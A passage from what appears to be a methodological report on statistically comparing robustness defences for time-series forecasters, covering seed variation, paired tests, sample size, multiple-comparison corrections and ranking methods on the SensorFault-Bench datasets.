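An operator who trains a separate forecaster for each of several hundred substations is affected by their total error, which is the number of models times the mean. That total includes the failures, so a median or trimmed mean would understate it. Under the worst fault, PatchTST's three undefended models had a mean MSE of 0.688, and its ensembles had a mean of 0.508. If these runs were typical, ensembles would reduce the total error under that fault by about a quarter. The medians, 0.465 and 0.459, show almost none of this reduction. The mean is the right quantity here, but three runs estimate it badly, so more runs are needed.

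The tail matters more to someone who installs a single model, or for whom one very bad forecast is far worse than many slightly bad ones. A suitable measure is the mean of the worst 5% of runs, known as conditional value at risk. Coakley and Gundersen considered this measure but rejected it because the tasks they compared had different error scales. That objection doesn't apply to defences tested on the same dataset with the same score. However, the measure is hard to use with 20 runs, because the worst 5% is a single run.

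Operators may also be able to test a trained model on realistic faults and retrain it if it does badly. A bad run then wastes some computing time but doesn't lead to bad forecasts in service. These operators need to know how many runs would fail the test and how well the others perform, and a mean over all runs gives neither figure.

### Common misreadings of error bars

Overlapping SD bars do not show that two methods perform equally well. More runs don't shrink the SD, so the bars can overlap even when both means are known almost exactly from a thousand runs. They can also overlap when one method does better in every run. On the wind-turbine data, TSMixer's degradation ratio was 1.284 ± 0.173 without a defence and 1.119 ± 0.017 with adversarial training (mean ± SD over three runs). The bars overlap slightly, but adversarial training lowered the ratio in all three runs.

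The opposite mistake is to treat a gap between the bars as proof of a difference. *Time-Prompt* (Wang, Li and Lan, 2025) tests a forecaster built on a language model with three seeds. It calls the forecaster's lead in MSE on ETTh1 clear because the gap of 0.0061 exceeds the sum of the two methods' SDs, 0.0044. This is the same as requiring that the SD bars don't overlap. If two equally good methods have normally distributed scores with the same spread, three runs of each will pass this test by chance about 8% of the time. With ten runs each, this happens less than once in a thousand comparisons. The rule's false-positive rate therefore depends on the number of runs, and with three it is above the usual 5%. The next section describes tests that take the number of runs into account.

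Wang and colleagues also apply the rule unevenly. On a dataset of Chinese carbon emissions, their model's MSE is 0.4736 ± 0.0104 and Time-LLM's is 0.4815. The gap of 0.0079 is smaller than their model's SD, but they say it is well outside the variation between runs. On ETTm1, their model's lead over PatchTST is 0.0108, which is less than the two models' SDs combined (0.0185).

A third error is to read an SD over datasets, horizons or architectures as variation between seeds. In *AROpt*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) trained the iTransformer forecaster on the Weather dataset with five seeds. Its mean MSE was 0.163, 0.205, 0.263 and 0.338 at horizons of 96, 192, 384 and 768 steps. The SD across these four horizons is 0.076, whereas the SD across seeds was 0.001 to 0.004. The SD across horizons reflects only that longer horizons are harder to forecast. A reader who mistook it for seed variation would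 dismiss real differences between methods.

A small spread can also mislead. In the first SensorFault-Bench run on the Beijing data, the ensemble's changes had a mean of 0.007 and an SD of only 0.023 across the five architectures. A reader could not have anticipated the −0.422 in the next run from an error bar based on that SD. Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap intervals over architectures they publish for each defence have the same limitation.

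### How recent papers report seeds

Coakley and Gundersen say that such studies usually use three to ten runs. In forecasting papers from 2025 and 2026, some results come from fewer runs, and the spread is often missing or reported for only a small part of the results.

Li and colleagues use one fixed seed, 2023, for their main results and copy the baseline scores from an earlier paper. Fixing the seed in advance prevents anyone from picking the luckiest run, but the result is still a single draw. Their appendix adds means and SDs over five seeds for their own method on one dataset, Weather. Most of these SDs are small, so the method's results on that dataset are fairly stable. The appendix doesn't give the spread of the baselines, which a reader also needs to judge the size of the improvement.

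Wang and colleagues average their main results over three seeds and four horizons without giving any spread. They report standard deviations separately, for three of their nine datasets at one horizon.

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* also gives three-seed means without SDs in its main table, and its comparison of model components uses a single seed. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 steps, replacing the model's variable-length patches with fixed ones raised MSE from 0.439 to at least 0.460. In a separate experiment, the SD over seeds in that setting was 0.013. If both versions vary that much, the difference between one run of each has an SD of 0.013 × √2 = 0.018, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.021.

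*MSAR* (2026), which adds a multi-resolution method to five existing forecasters, is more open about the problem. Its submission checklist for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, states that the paper does not report suitable error bars and that averaging over horizons does not measure uncertainty from seeds. In 17 of the paper's 50 MSE comparisons, adding the method changes the result by 0.002 or less. Some of these small differences may be real, particularly for a stable model such as DLinear, but readers can't tell which without repeated runs on different seeds.

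Reporting only the best seed is worse than reporting one fixed seed, because it is biased as well as noisy. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 SDs better than the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. The bias is larger for methods with more spread, so reporting the best seed favors less stable methods.

A single published score can be misleading. Coakley and Gundersen describe a case from language processing in which two systems for finding names in text had reported scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When Reimers and Gurevych retrained both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score usually did better.

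Training several models and keeping the one with the lowest validation error is legitimate, as long as every method gets the same number of attempts. It is never legitimate to choose by test error, because an operator has to choose a model before its errors on future data are known.

### A model table row

The NeurIPS guidelines ask authors to state which sources of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it and whether it is an SD or an SE. They also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. A row for the ensemble that meets these requirements could look like this:

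| Defence | Change in ratio, each run | Mean | SD | 95% interval | Median | Worse by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007, −0.422, 0.092 | −0.108 | 0.276 | −0.79 to 0.58 | 0.007 | 1 of 15 models |

*Caption: Change in degradation ratio under each model's worst fault on the Beijing air-quality data, ensemble minus undefended baseline with the same architecture and seed. Negative values are improvements. Each run is an average over five architectures. The three runs (seeds 42, 1001 and 1002) repeat the hyperparameter search and training, with the same test windows and fault draws. SD is the standard deviation between runs. The interval is the mean ± 4.30 × SD/√3, assumes normally distributed changes and does not cover other test periods or datasets. The last column counts architectures and runs separately. PatchTST accounts for most of the spread; without it the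 mean is −0.008 and the interval is −0.05 to 0.04.*

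## Testing whether one defence beats another

Separate error bars for two defences can't show which is better, because they leave out how the two results rise and fall together. A test works on the difference between them instead, in six steps:

1. State the claim: which defences, score, datasets and architectures it concerns, and whether it is about two particular trained models or about two ways of training.
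2. Choose the unit of replication, which is whatever the experiment has to repeat independently to support that claim. It may be a seed, an architecture, a dataset or a stretch of time.
3. Pair the results, so that both defences have the same dataset, architecture, seed and perturbation draws.
4. Average the paired differences.
5. Calculate an interval from how much the differences vary between units.
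6. Compare the interval with the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

Researchers should settle the claim, the unit and the smallest important difference before they see any results.

### A worked comparison on the Beijing data

Adversarial training with PGD and training with random noise were the two strongest defences that Windmann and colleagues tested on the Beijing air quality data. The claim to test is that, averaged over the five architectures, one reduces the degradation ratio more than the other when someone repeats the search and training, so the unit of analysis is the seed.

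| Change in degradation ratio | Seed 42 | Seed 1001 | Seed 1002 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | −0.136 | −0.341 | −0.170 | −0.216 | 0.110 |
| Noise training | −0.146 | −0.366 | −0.169 | −0.227 | 0.121 |
| PGD minus noise | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.001 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Treating the first two rows as independent samples gives an SE of √((0.110² + 0.121²)/3) = 0.094 for the difference between the means. The 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.27, which is too wide to be useful. Pairing the results by seed reduces the SE to 0.013/√3, or about 0.008. With the multiplier of 4.30 for three pairs, the interval is −0.02 to 0.04. Reaching the same SE without pairing would take more than 150 times as many seeds.

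Pairing works so well here because the two rows have a correlation of 0.998. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Both changes are measured from the same undefended models, which cancel:

(PGD − baseline) − (noise − baseline) = PGD − noise.

Almost any defence looked good compared with the fragile undefended PatchTST model from seed 1001. Five of the six defences that Windmann and colleagues tried on PatchTST appeared to lower its ratio at that seed, by between 0.2 and 2.1. The exception was adaptive robust loss, which adjusts how much weight large errors receive during training. The same bad baseline contributed to all five improvements, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence.

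The two defences share a baseline, but they were also trained and tuned under the same master seed, which probably affected both in the same way. At seed 1001, PatchTST's ratio was still about 2.4 with PGD training and 2.3 with noise training, compared with 1.25 to 1.27 at the other two seeds. Comparing the defended models directly, without subtracting a baseline, would remove the arithmetic link between them but not the link through the seed, and only pairing by seed deals with both.

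Pairing results by seed tends to widen the confidence interval when sharing a seed does not make the two defences' results correlated. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, whereas two independent groups of three leave about four, so pairing raises the 95% t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. With three seeds, pairing gives a narrower interval only if the correlation is above roughly 0.58, but with ten seeds this threshold falls to about 0.14.

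### Comparing the interval with a difference that matters

Suppose an operator decides in advance that a change of less than 0.05 in the ratio is unimportant. At a clean MSE of 0.33, a change of 0.05 is about 0.017 of extra MSE during the worst fault. The interval for PGD minus noise, −0.02 to 0.04, lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so for this operator the two defences are equivalent on this score and dataset. This is a stronger conclusion than "no significant difference". With a threshold of 0.02, the result would be inconclusive.

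Compared with no defence, PGD training gives a mean reduction of 0.216, but the interval for the change runs from −0.49 to 0.06 because the fragile baseline does not cancel in this comparison. The benchmark can therefore be used to judge fairly precisely which of two defences is better, but not how much either helps. Leaving out PatchTST narrows the interval for PGD training to between −0.23 and −0.10, which is good evidence that it helps the other four architectures.

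An interval can also exclude zero and still include differences too small to matter. That result supports the claim that A is better than B, but not that A is better by enough to be worth using. Readers can't make this distinction from a *p*-value alone, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the defences were equally good.

### Choosing a test

| Test | How it works | What it assumes |
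|---|---|---|
| Welch's *t*-test | Divides the difference between two means by an SE built from both SDs | Independent runs and roughly normal scores; the SDs may differ |
| Paired *t*-test | Divides the mean paired difference by its SE | Independent pairs and roughly normal differences |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Ranks the differences by size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones | Independent pairs and differences spread symmetrically around their centre |
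| Sign-flip permutation test | Recalculates the mean difference for every combination of plus and minus signs | Without a real effect, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign |
| Bootstrap | Resamples the differences with replacement and recalculates the mean each time | A sample large enough to resemble the population |

Welch's test suits runs that have nothing in common, such as results from two laboratories. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023), in *TSPP*, a benchmarking framework for forecasters, proposed an unpaired test of this kind. They retrained the best configuration of each model 256 times on two datasets and 64 times on two others. With *K* runs of each model, the statistic should be

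*t* = (*E₁* − *E₂*) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/*K*),

where *E* is a model's mean error and σ its SD. The formula printed in the paper has *K* where √*K* belongs, which would make *t* 16 times too large with 256 runs. Readers who reuse it should correct this first.

In their many runs on Electricity, the attention-based forecaster TFT averaged an MAE of 41.72 (SD 0.714), and the fully connected network N-HITS averaged 42.30 (SD 0.093). The SE of the difference is 0.045, so TFT's lead of 0.58 is almost 13 SEs, too large to attribute to chance. But an operator trains only one model, and TFT's error varies a lot between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a single N-HITS model would beat a single TFT model about one time in five.

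Extreme failures can keep a *t*-test from detecting a large difference, even with many runs. On a dataset of Wikipedia page views, the recurrent forecaster DeepAR had a mean MAE of 9,109 over 64 runs, against 323 for N-BEATS. DeepAR's SD was 47,456, which gives the difference an SE of about 5,900 and a *t* of only 1.5. The failed runs that raise DeepAR's mean also inflate its SE, so the test can't confirm a difference that is obvious from the table. Forecasters' errors across seeds are often skewed toward high values in this way.

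Rank and permutation tests are less sensitive to outliers, but they need at least six pairs to give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05. If two defences are equally good, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so three differences all have the same sign with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. This is the smallest two-sided *p*-value either test can give with three pairs. The minimum falls to 0.125 with four pairs, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six, and it occurs only when all the differences have the same sign.

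The *t*-test can give a lower *p*-value than the permutation test because it assumes normality. PGD training reduced the ratio on the Beijing data at all three seeds. For that comparison with the baseline, the paired *t*-test gives *p* = 0.08 and the permutation test gives 0.25. For PGD against noise training, the values are 0.27 and 0.50. When the two tests differ this much, the conclusion depends on the assumption of normality, which three points are too few to check.

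The bootstrap does badly with so few values, even though it appears to need no assumptions. Three differences can be resampled in 27 equally likely ways, one of which gives the lowest value three times and another the highest value three times. Each of these has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The "95%" interval therefore always runs from the lowest difference to the highest, and for a symmetric distribution it contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

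A reasonable default is the paired *t*-interval, with every difference listed beside it and a permutation test once there are six or more pairs. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a benchmark's designers prescribe the test, the number of repeated experiments, the sources of variation to randomize and the significance level. This stops each author from picking whichever test gives the best result and gives later papers a common standard.

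### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeds depends on the SD of the paired differences, *s*, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. With *n* seeds, the SE is *s*/√*n*. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the observed mean is more than 1.96 SEs from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 SEs beyond that limit, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its mean. So

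δ = (1.96 + 0.84) *s*/√*n*, which gives *n* = 7.85 (*s*/δ)², or about 8 (*s*/δ)².

The derivation treats *s* as known. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate *s* and use the larger multipliers of the *t*-distribution, which raises the required number of seeds by two or three.

| SD ÷ smallest difference | Seeds by the formula | Seeds for a paired *t*-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
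| 2 | 31 | 34 |
| 3 | 71 | 73 |
| 4 | 126 | 128 |

Halving the difference to be detected, δ, quadruples the number of seeds needed. Unpaired runs need about 16 (SD/δ)² seeds for each method, where SD is now the standard deviation of a single method's scores, so weak pairing requires many more seeds.

On the Beijing data, the difference between PGD and noise has an SD of 0.013. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between them would take about 16 paired seeds, or about 2,100 seeds per method without pairing. The difference between PGD and the undefended baseline has an SD of 0.110, and detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 40 seeds. Detecting the same change for the ensemble, which has an SD of 0.276, would take about 240 seeds.

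Whether forty seeds are feasible depends on the dataset. In SensorFault-Bench, training every architecture and defence with one seed took 17.6 GPU-hours on the Beijing data and 512.5 on Traffic. Forty seeds would take about 700 GPU-hours on Beijing and more than 20,000 on Traffic. Researchers with a fixed compute budget may learn more from running many seeds on the small datasets than from running three on all of them, as long as they limit their claims to the datasets they tested.

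These estimates are rough because each SD comes from only three runs, and the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the SD. With a pilot of ten seeds, the 95% interval for the SD runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimated SD.

The researchers should then fix the final number of runs and complete them all before testing. If they test after each batch and stop as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

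### When seeds are the wrong unit

Running more seeds supports a claim about retraining the same architectures on the same data. Wider claims about other architectures or datasets require testing on more of them, and SensorFault-Bench has few of either.

| The claim holds | Unit | Number in SensorFault-Bench | Smallest possible *p* in a sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| when someone retrains the models | Seed | 3 | 0.25 |
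| for other architectures | Architecture | 5 | 0.0625 |
| for other datasets | Dataset | 4 | 0.125 |

The choice of unit can change whether one defence appears to beat another. On the Beijing data, PGD training and noise training had nearly equal degradation ratios, but PGD training had a lower MSE under the worst fault, by 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 at the three seeds. With the seed as the unit, the interval for PGD minus noise is −0.023 to −0.019, and the paired *t*-test gives *p* = 0.0008. Averaging over the seeds and keeping the architectures separate instead shows where the advantage comes from.

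| | DLinear | GRU | ModernTCN | TSMixer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD minus noise, MSE under worst fault | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | **−0.103** | −0.003 |

Nearly all of the difference between PGD and noise training comes from TSMixer, whose clean MSE rose by 0.067 to 0.105 with noise training. If someone retrains these five architectures, PGD will very probably have the lower average again. With the architecture as the unit, however, the interval is −0.08 to 0.04, which includes zero, so there is little reason to expect the same result from a sixth architecture.

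Pooling all 15 differences as if they were independent gives a third interval, −0.045 to 0.003, which fits neither claim. The three TSMixer results repeat one finding, so counting them as three architectures overstates the evidence.

Windmann and colleagues calculate the published interval for each defence by resampling the five pairs of defended and undefended models from the first seed, one pair per architecture, and recalculating the mean change. The intervals show how much the mean depends on which of these architectures are included. They do not include variation from retraining, the search for settings, the fault draws or the choice of dataset. On the Beijing data, 9 of the 14 mean changes in the ratio from the two later seeds fell outside the first seed's intervals, while almost none did on the other three datasets.

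Even as a description of architectures, these intervals are too narrow. For PGD training on the Beijing data, the published bootstrap interval for the change in ratio is −0.246 to −0.033, while a *t*-interval from the same five values runs from −0.31 to 0.03. All five architectures improved, so every possible resample has a negative mean and the bootstrap interval must exclude zero. Yet if each architecture were equally likely to improve or worsen, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. Windmann and colleagues call the intervals conservative summaries and say that they are not significance tests, and the second claim is safer to rely on than the first.

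A researcher who compares defences on several datasets also has to decide whether "better" means better on average or better on every dataset, a distinction made by Dehghani and colleagues. For testing whether a method is better on average, they cite a recommendation to apply the Wilcoxon test with one value per dataset, but they warn that it has little power when there are few datasets. With four datasets, it can't reach *p* = 0.05 at all. To test whether a method is better on every dataset, a researcher tests each one separately and corrects for the number of tests.

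### Dependence in time

All the seeds and architectures share one test period, so none of the intervals above accounts for how results might differ in another season. The thousands of test windows don't solve this, because they overlap and come from the same period. The last fifth of ETTh1 has about 3,480 hours, enough for only 36 non-overlapping horizons of 96 hours.

The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard method in economic forecasting, takes this overlap into account. For each time *t* at which both models issue a forecast, it uses the difference in loss *dₜ*. It then divides the average difference by an SE that includes the correlation between nearby times:

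DM = mean(*d*) / √(*V*/*T*), where *V* = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{*h*−1}).

*T* is the number of forecasts, *h* is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance *k* steps apart. The sum stops at *h* − 1 because forecasts issued *h* or more steps apart share no target hours. A DM value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level in large samples.

Overlap alone can make *V* very large. Suppose the loss differences at individual hours were independent, and each window averaged 96 of them. The correlation between two windows would then fall linearly from 1 for identical windows to 0 for windows 96 hours apart. Adding up the terms gives *V* = 96γ₀. The 3,389 overlapping horizons in the ETTh1 test period would carry as much information as 35 independent ones, and an SE that ignored the overlap would be almost ten times too small. Real loss differences often stay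 correlated for longer than one horizon, for example throughout a cold spell, which reduces the information further.

With a horizon of 96, the test requires estimating 95 covariances from data worth about 36 independent observations. The estimates are poor, and *V* can even be negative. One remedy is to give less weight to the covariances at long lags. The test also compares two fixed sets of forecasts, so a significant result applies to the two trained models and not to the defences that produced them.

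Block resampling avoids estimating the covariances one by one. It works like the bootstrap, but it draws blocks of consecutive forecasts and joins them until the sample is as long as the original. This preserves the correlation within each block. Blocks have to be at least as long as the horizon, and longer if weather or demand keeps the errors correlated for longer. Each block must contain both defences' results for all series at the same times to preserve the pairing.

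Zhang and colleagues use this method in *HopFormer* and treat variation between seeds separately. They average each model's losses over three seeds at every forecast date, take the difference between two models, and resample blocks of dates 10,000 times. For a year of daily electricity price forecasts, they mainly use 7-day blocks and check the results with 14-day and 28-day blocks. They call a difference stable only if it keeps the same sign and remains significant at all three block lengths after correction for multiple comparisons.

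The block length can determine whether a difference counts as significant. HopFormer had a lower error than TSMixerX on electricity prices (MASE of 0.524 against 0.596). The corrected *p*-value was 0.0495 with 7-day blocks, just under the 0.05 threshold, but rose to 0.48 in the least favourable check. For shop sales in the Rossmann data, Zhang and colleagues had 46 forecast dates and required at least 48 for the longest blocks, so they did not call any difference stable.

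A difference that is stable in this sense still depends on which models happened to be trained. On synthetic electricity data, HopFormer's mean error was 0.175, and its lead of 2.85 over TiDE passed the block test at every block length. But TiDE's SD across seeds (3.261) was larger than that lead. Treating the seed as the unit gives the difference an SE of about 1.9 and an interval that extends far to both sides of zero. HopFormer may well have won at every seed, but the block test shows only that these three TiDE models would probably do worse on average on other dates too.

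A claim about retrained models on new dates has to account for uncertainty from both the training seed and the test dates. If the two are roughly independent, their squared SEs add. HopFormer's lead over TimeMixer on the same data was 0.204, with a block interval of 0.156 to 0.253, which implies an SE of about 0.025. The SDs across seeds were 0.013 and 0.046, which give a seed SE of √((0.013² + 0.046²)/3) = 0.028 if the runs are treated as unpaired. The combined SE is √(0.025² + 0.028²) = 0.037, about 50% larger than the block SE alone. The lead is still more than five times the combined SE.

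Neither calculation accounts for a change in conditions during the test period. Zhang and colleagues report that HopFormer's lead over TimeMixer was 0.360 in the first half of the year and 0.049 in the second. Both figures lie outside the block interval for the full year, because block resampling assumes that the difference fluctuates around a steady level. Dehghani and colleagues recommend that benchmarks supply several fixed splits of each dataset. For forecasting, these would be successive test periods, each with models trained only on earlier data. A defence that led in every period would have much stronger support than one that led over a single long period.

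## Ranking several defences and the standard a ranking must meet

A paired test gives an interval for the difference between two defences. A ranking of seven defences is correct only if every pair is in the right order, so it needs more evidence than a single comparison. Small changes to the benchmark can also change the ranking.

### How ranks move between training runs

Windmann and colleagues report each defence's average change in the degradation ratio for each of three seeds. The table ranks the defences by their results on the Beijing air-quality data, with 1 for the largest reduction.

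| Defence | Ranks at seeds 42, 1001, 1002 | Mean change | Ranks over the four shared architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 1, 2, 2 | −0.227 | 1, 1, 2 |
| PGD training | 2, 3, 1 | −0.216 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Fault augmentation | 3, 4, 5 | −0.083 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Adaptive robust loss | 4, 7, 3 | 0.102 | 4, 6, 3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 5, 5, 4 | −0.017 | 5, 5, 6 |
| Ensemble | **6, 1, 7** | −0.108 | 6, 4, 5 |
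| RevIN | 7, 6, 6 | 0.065 | 7, 7, 7 |

A paper that used only seed 1001 would have recommended the ensemble, while one that used only seed 1002 would have ranked it last of the seven. The ensemble ranks third by mean change, although it did not rank third in any single run. Noise training and PGD training stayed in the top three, but their order changed.

The published averages are not directly comparable, because RevIN's covers four architectures and the others cover five. At seeds 1001 and 1002, RevIN avoided last place only because another defence did very badly on PatchTST, which RevIN's average excludes. The last column of the table ranks all seven defences on the four architectures they share. In that ranking, RevIN is last at all three seeds, and noise training and PGD training always take the first two places. If the seven defences were equally good and every order equally likely,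 the same two would lead at all three seeds only once in 441 times. This is good evidence that these two lead on the four shared architectures, but it doesn't show which of them is better.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Seven defences make 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs, and comparing each with the undefended baseline adds seven more. If all seven defences were equally good, with independent and normally distributed scores, testing every pair of them at the 5% level would still give at least one false difference about 44% of the time.

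Holm's correction keeps that probability at 5% or below. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The table shows the results for the seven comparisons with the baseline on Traffic, using paired *t*-tests over the three seeds.

| Defence | Mean change in ratio | *p* | Holm's limit | Passes |
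|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevIN | 0.277 | 0.0007 | 0.0071 | Yes, as a harm |
| Ensemble | −0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Randomized smoothing | −0.020 | 0.007 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.008 | 0.049 | 0.0125 | No |
| PGD training | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.0167 | No |
| Fault augmentation | **−0.026** | 0.120 | 0.0250 | No |
| Noise training | 0.007 | 0.261 | 0.0500 | No |

Fault augmentation has the largest mean reduction and would rank first, but its effect varied so much between seeds (−0.025, −0.009 and −0.043) that it is not significantly different from zero. The defences with the second and third largest mean reductions pass the test. Adaptive robust loss would have been a significant improvement without the correction. Smoothing passes only on the ratio, and its MSE under the worst fault rose at all three seeds. These *p*-values again assume normality.

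A full ranking must meet a stricter threshold, because the smallest of its 21 *p*-values has to fall below 0.0024. On the Beijing data, with the averages as published, the smallest is 0.020, for noise training against fault augmentation, so no two defences can be distinguished, even though the table of ranks appears to order all seven. A sign-flip test needs at least ten seeds to reach 0.0024, compared with six for a single planned comparison. Researchers who only want to know whether each defence helps should say so beforehand and correct for seven tests instead of 21.

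### Average ranks and the Friedman test

Many papers compare methods by ranking them on each dataset and averaging the ranks. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* gives the usual reason, which is that datasets differ in difficulty and ranks put the results on one scale. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) describes the convention that tied methods each receive the average of the places they occupy.

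The Friedman test then asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. For *k* methods and *N* datasets, with *Rⱼ* the average rank of method *j*, the statistic is

χ² = 12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ*Rⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4].

The table applies this to SensorFault-Bench, using each defence's change in the degradation ratio averaged over the three seeds.

| Defence | Beijing | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic | Average change | Average rank |
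|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | −0.108 | −0.034 | −0.004 | −0.020 | −0.042 | **2.4** |
| Noise training | −0.227 | −0.042 | −0.002 | 0.007 | **−0.066** | 2.8 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.083 | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.026 | −0.030 | 3.0 |
| PGD training | −0.216 | −0.065 | 0.000 | 0.018 | **−0.066** | 3.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | −0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.020 | −0.009 | 4.5 |
| Adaptive robust loss | 0.102 | 0.097 | −0.002 | −0.008 | 0.047 | 5.0 |
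| RevIN | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.277 | 0.141 | 6.8 |

The statistic is 12.1, which gives *p* = 0.06. Leaving out RevIN and reranking the other six gives *p* = 0.38. The test therefore comes close to detecting only that RevIN is worse than the rest.

Four datasets are too few to separate these seven methods by average rank. After a significant Friedman test, researchers often use the Nemenyi test, in which two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least *q*√(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)) apart. With seven methods (*k* = 7) and four datasets (*N* = 4), *q* is 2.95 at the 5% level and the required gap is 4.5 places out of a possible six. The best method, the ensemble, and the worst, RevIN, are only 4.4 places apart. Ten datasets would reduce the required gap to 2.8, and separating two methods one place apart would require 82 datasets. *MARS* (2026) notes that the test often misses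 real differences when there are few datasets, and *GraphNetz* (2026) warns that even ten tasks are rarely enough to confirm small gaps.

A significant Friedman test doesn't identify the best method. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark of epidemic forecasting, the test gave *p*-values well below 0.01 for every horizon and error measure, but the follow-up test found no significant differences among the leading foundation models.

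With average ranks, whether two methods differ significantly can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison, and adding datasets doesn't fix this. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) compares two classifiers on 54 datasets, each time alongside two of five others. The difference between the original two was significant in seven of the ten possible groups, although their scores were the same in all ten.

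Researchers proposing a new defence could exploit this unintentionally by including several weaker versions of their own method in the comparison. On datasets where the new defence beats a rival, some of the weaker versions also beat the rival, which widens the gap in rank. Where the new defence loses, the weaker versions rank below both, so the gap stays at one place. The average gap therefore grows in the new defence's favour. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair directly, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, and correcting for the number of pairs.

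### When a defence helps on one dataset and harms on another

In the table above, noise training and PGD training have the best average change, but the ensemble has the best average rank. Over four-fifths of PGD training's total change comes from the Beijing data, where one fragile baseline inflated it. The average rank limits this effect but counts a lead of 0.002 on ETTh1 as much as a lead of 0.1 on Beijing.

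The choice of datasets matters at least as much as the choice of average. SensorFault-Bench has four datasets, and ranking defences by average change over each of the six possible pairs gives four different winners.

| Datasets averaged | Best defence |
|---|---|
| Beijing and wind turbine | PGD training |
| Wind turbine and ETTh1 | PGD training |
| Beijing and ETTh1 | Noise training |
| Beijing and Traffic | Noise training |
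| Wind turbine and Traffic | Ensemble |
| ETTh1 and Traffic | Fault augmentation |

Dehghani and colleagues found the same problem in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks on which they compared about 55 models. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, there were six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. They also point out that averaging across tasks favours methods that do reasonably well on all of them over those that do very well on one.

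An average effect is useful to someone who will run a mixture of systems and knows how common each kind is, but an operator with one system needs the result on the most similar dataset. PGD training lowers the ratio on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, does not change it on ETTh1 and raises it on Traffic. These separate results are more informative than the average effect of −0.066. A paper that reports an average should also give the weights and the largest harm on any dataset.

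### Rank intervals and tied groups

A rank can have a confidence interval. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds one from pairwise tests. With 1 as the best rank, a method's interval runs from one plus the number of methods significantly better than it to the total number of methods minus the number significantly worse. The paper corrects each method's comparisons with Holm's procedure.

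On the Beijing averages as published, every defence's rank interval runs from 1 to 7. On the four shared architectures, noise training and PGD training each have an interval of 1 to 2 and RevIN has 4 to 7, while the other four defences' intervals each cover at least five places. The data therefore support a tie for first between noise training and PGD training, with RevIN a weak candidate for last place and the order of the other four unresolved. A partial order, which leaves some pairs without a stated winner, summarises these results more accurately than a list from first to seventh.

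A popular alternative is a bootstrap that records how often each method takes each rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for language model leaderboards and puts models with overlapping rank intervals in the same tier. Bootstrap intervals are less reliable when methods are truly tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, they contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them, whereas Neuhof and Benjamini's own method stayed at 98% or above. If two equal methods happen to differ in the sample, the resamples centre on that difference and tend to repeat the accidental order. Ties are likely in robustness benchmarks because defences with no real effect are common.

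Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a method's rank on a new dataset, assuming the dataset comes from the same population as the tested ones. Their procedure needs at least three datasets to give a useful interval. With four, it can guarantee at most 55% coverage when the intervals for the individual datasets are at the 95% level. Guaranteeing 90% coverage would take 39 datasets. SensorFault-Bench has four, so its results give little information about how the defences would rank on a fifth.

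These intervals are valid for a single check of the results after an experiment ends. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. A public leaderboard that keeps adding runs needs such intervals.

### Equal tuning

A defence can look better than its baseline because it received more tuning. Reporting only the best seed causes a similar bias. If the scores of all settings are independent draws from one normal distribution, the best of 40 settings for a defence would beat the best of five for a baseline by one standard deviation on average, even if the defence did nothing. The lead would be smaller in practice, because the setting that does best in validation is rarely the best on test data.

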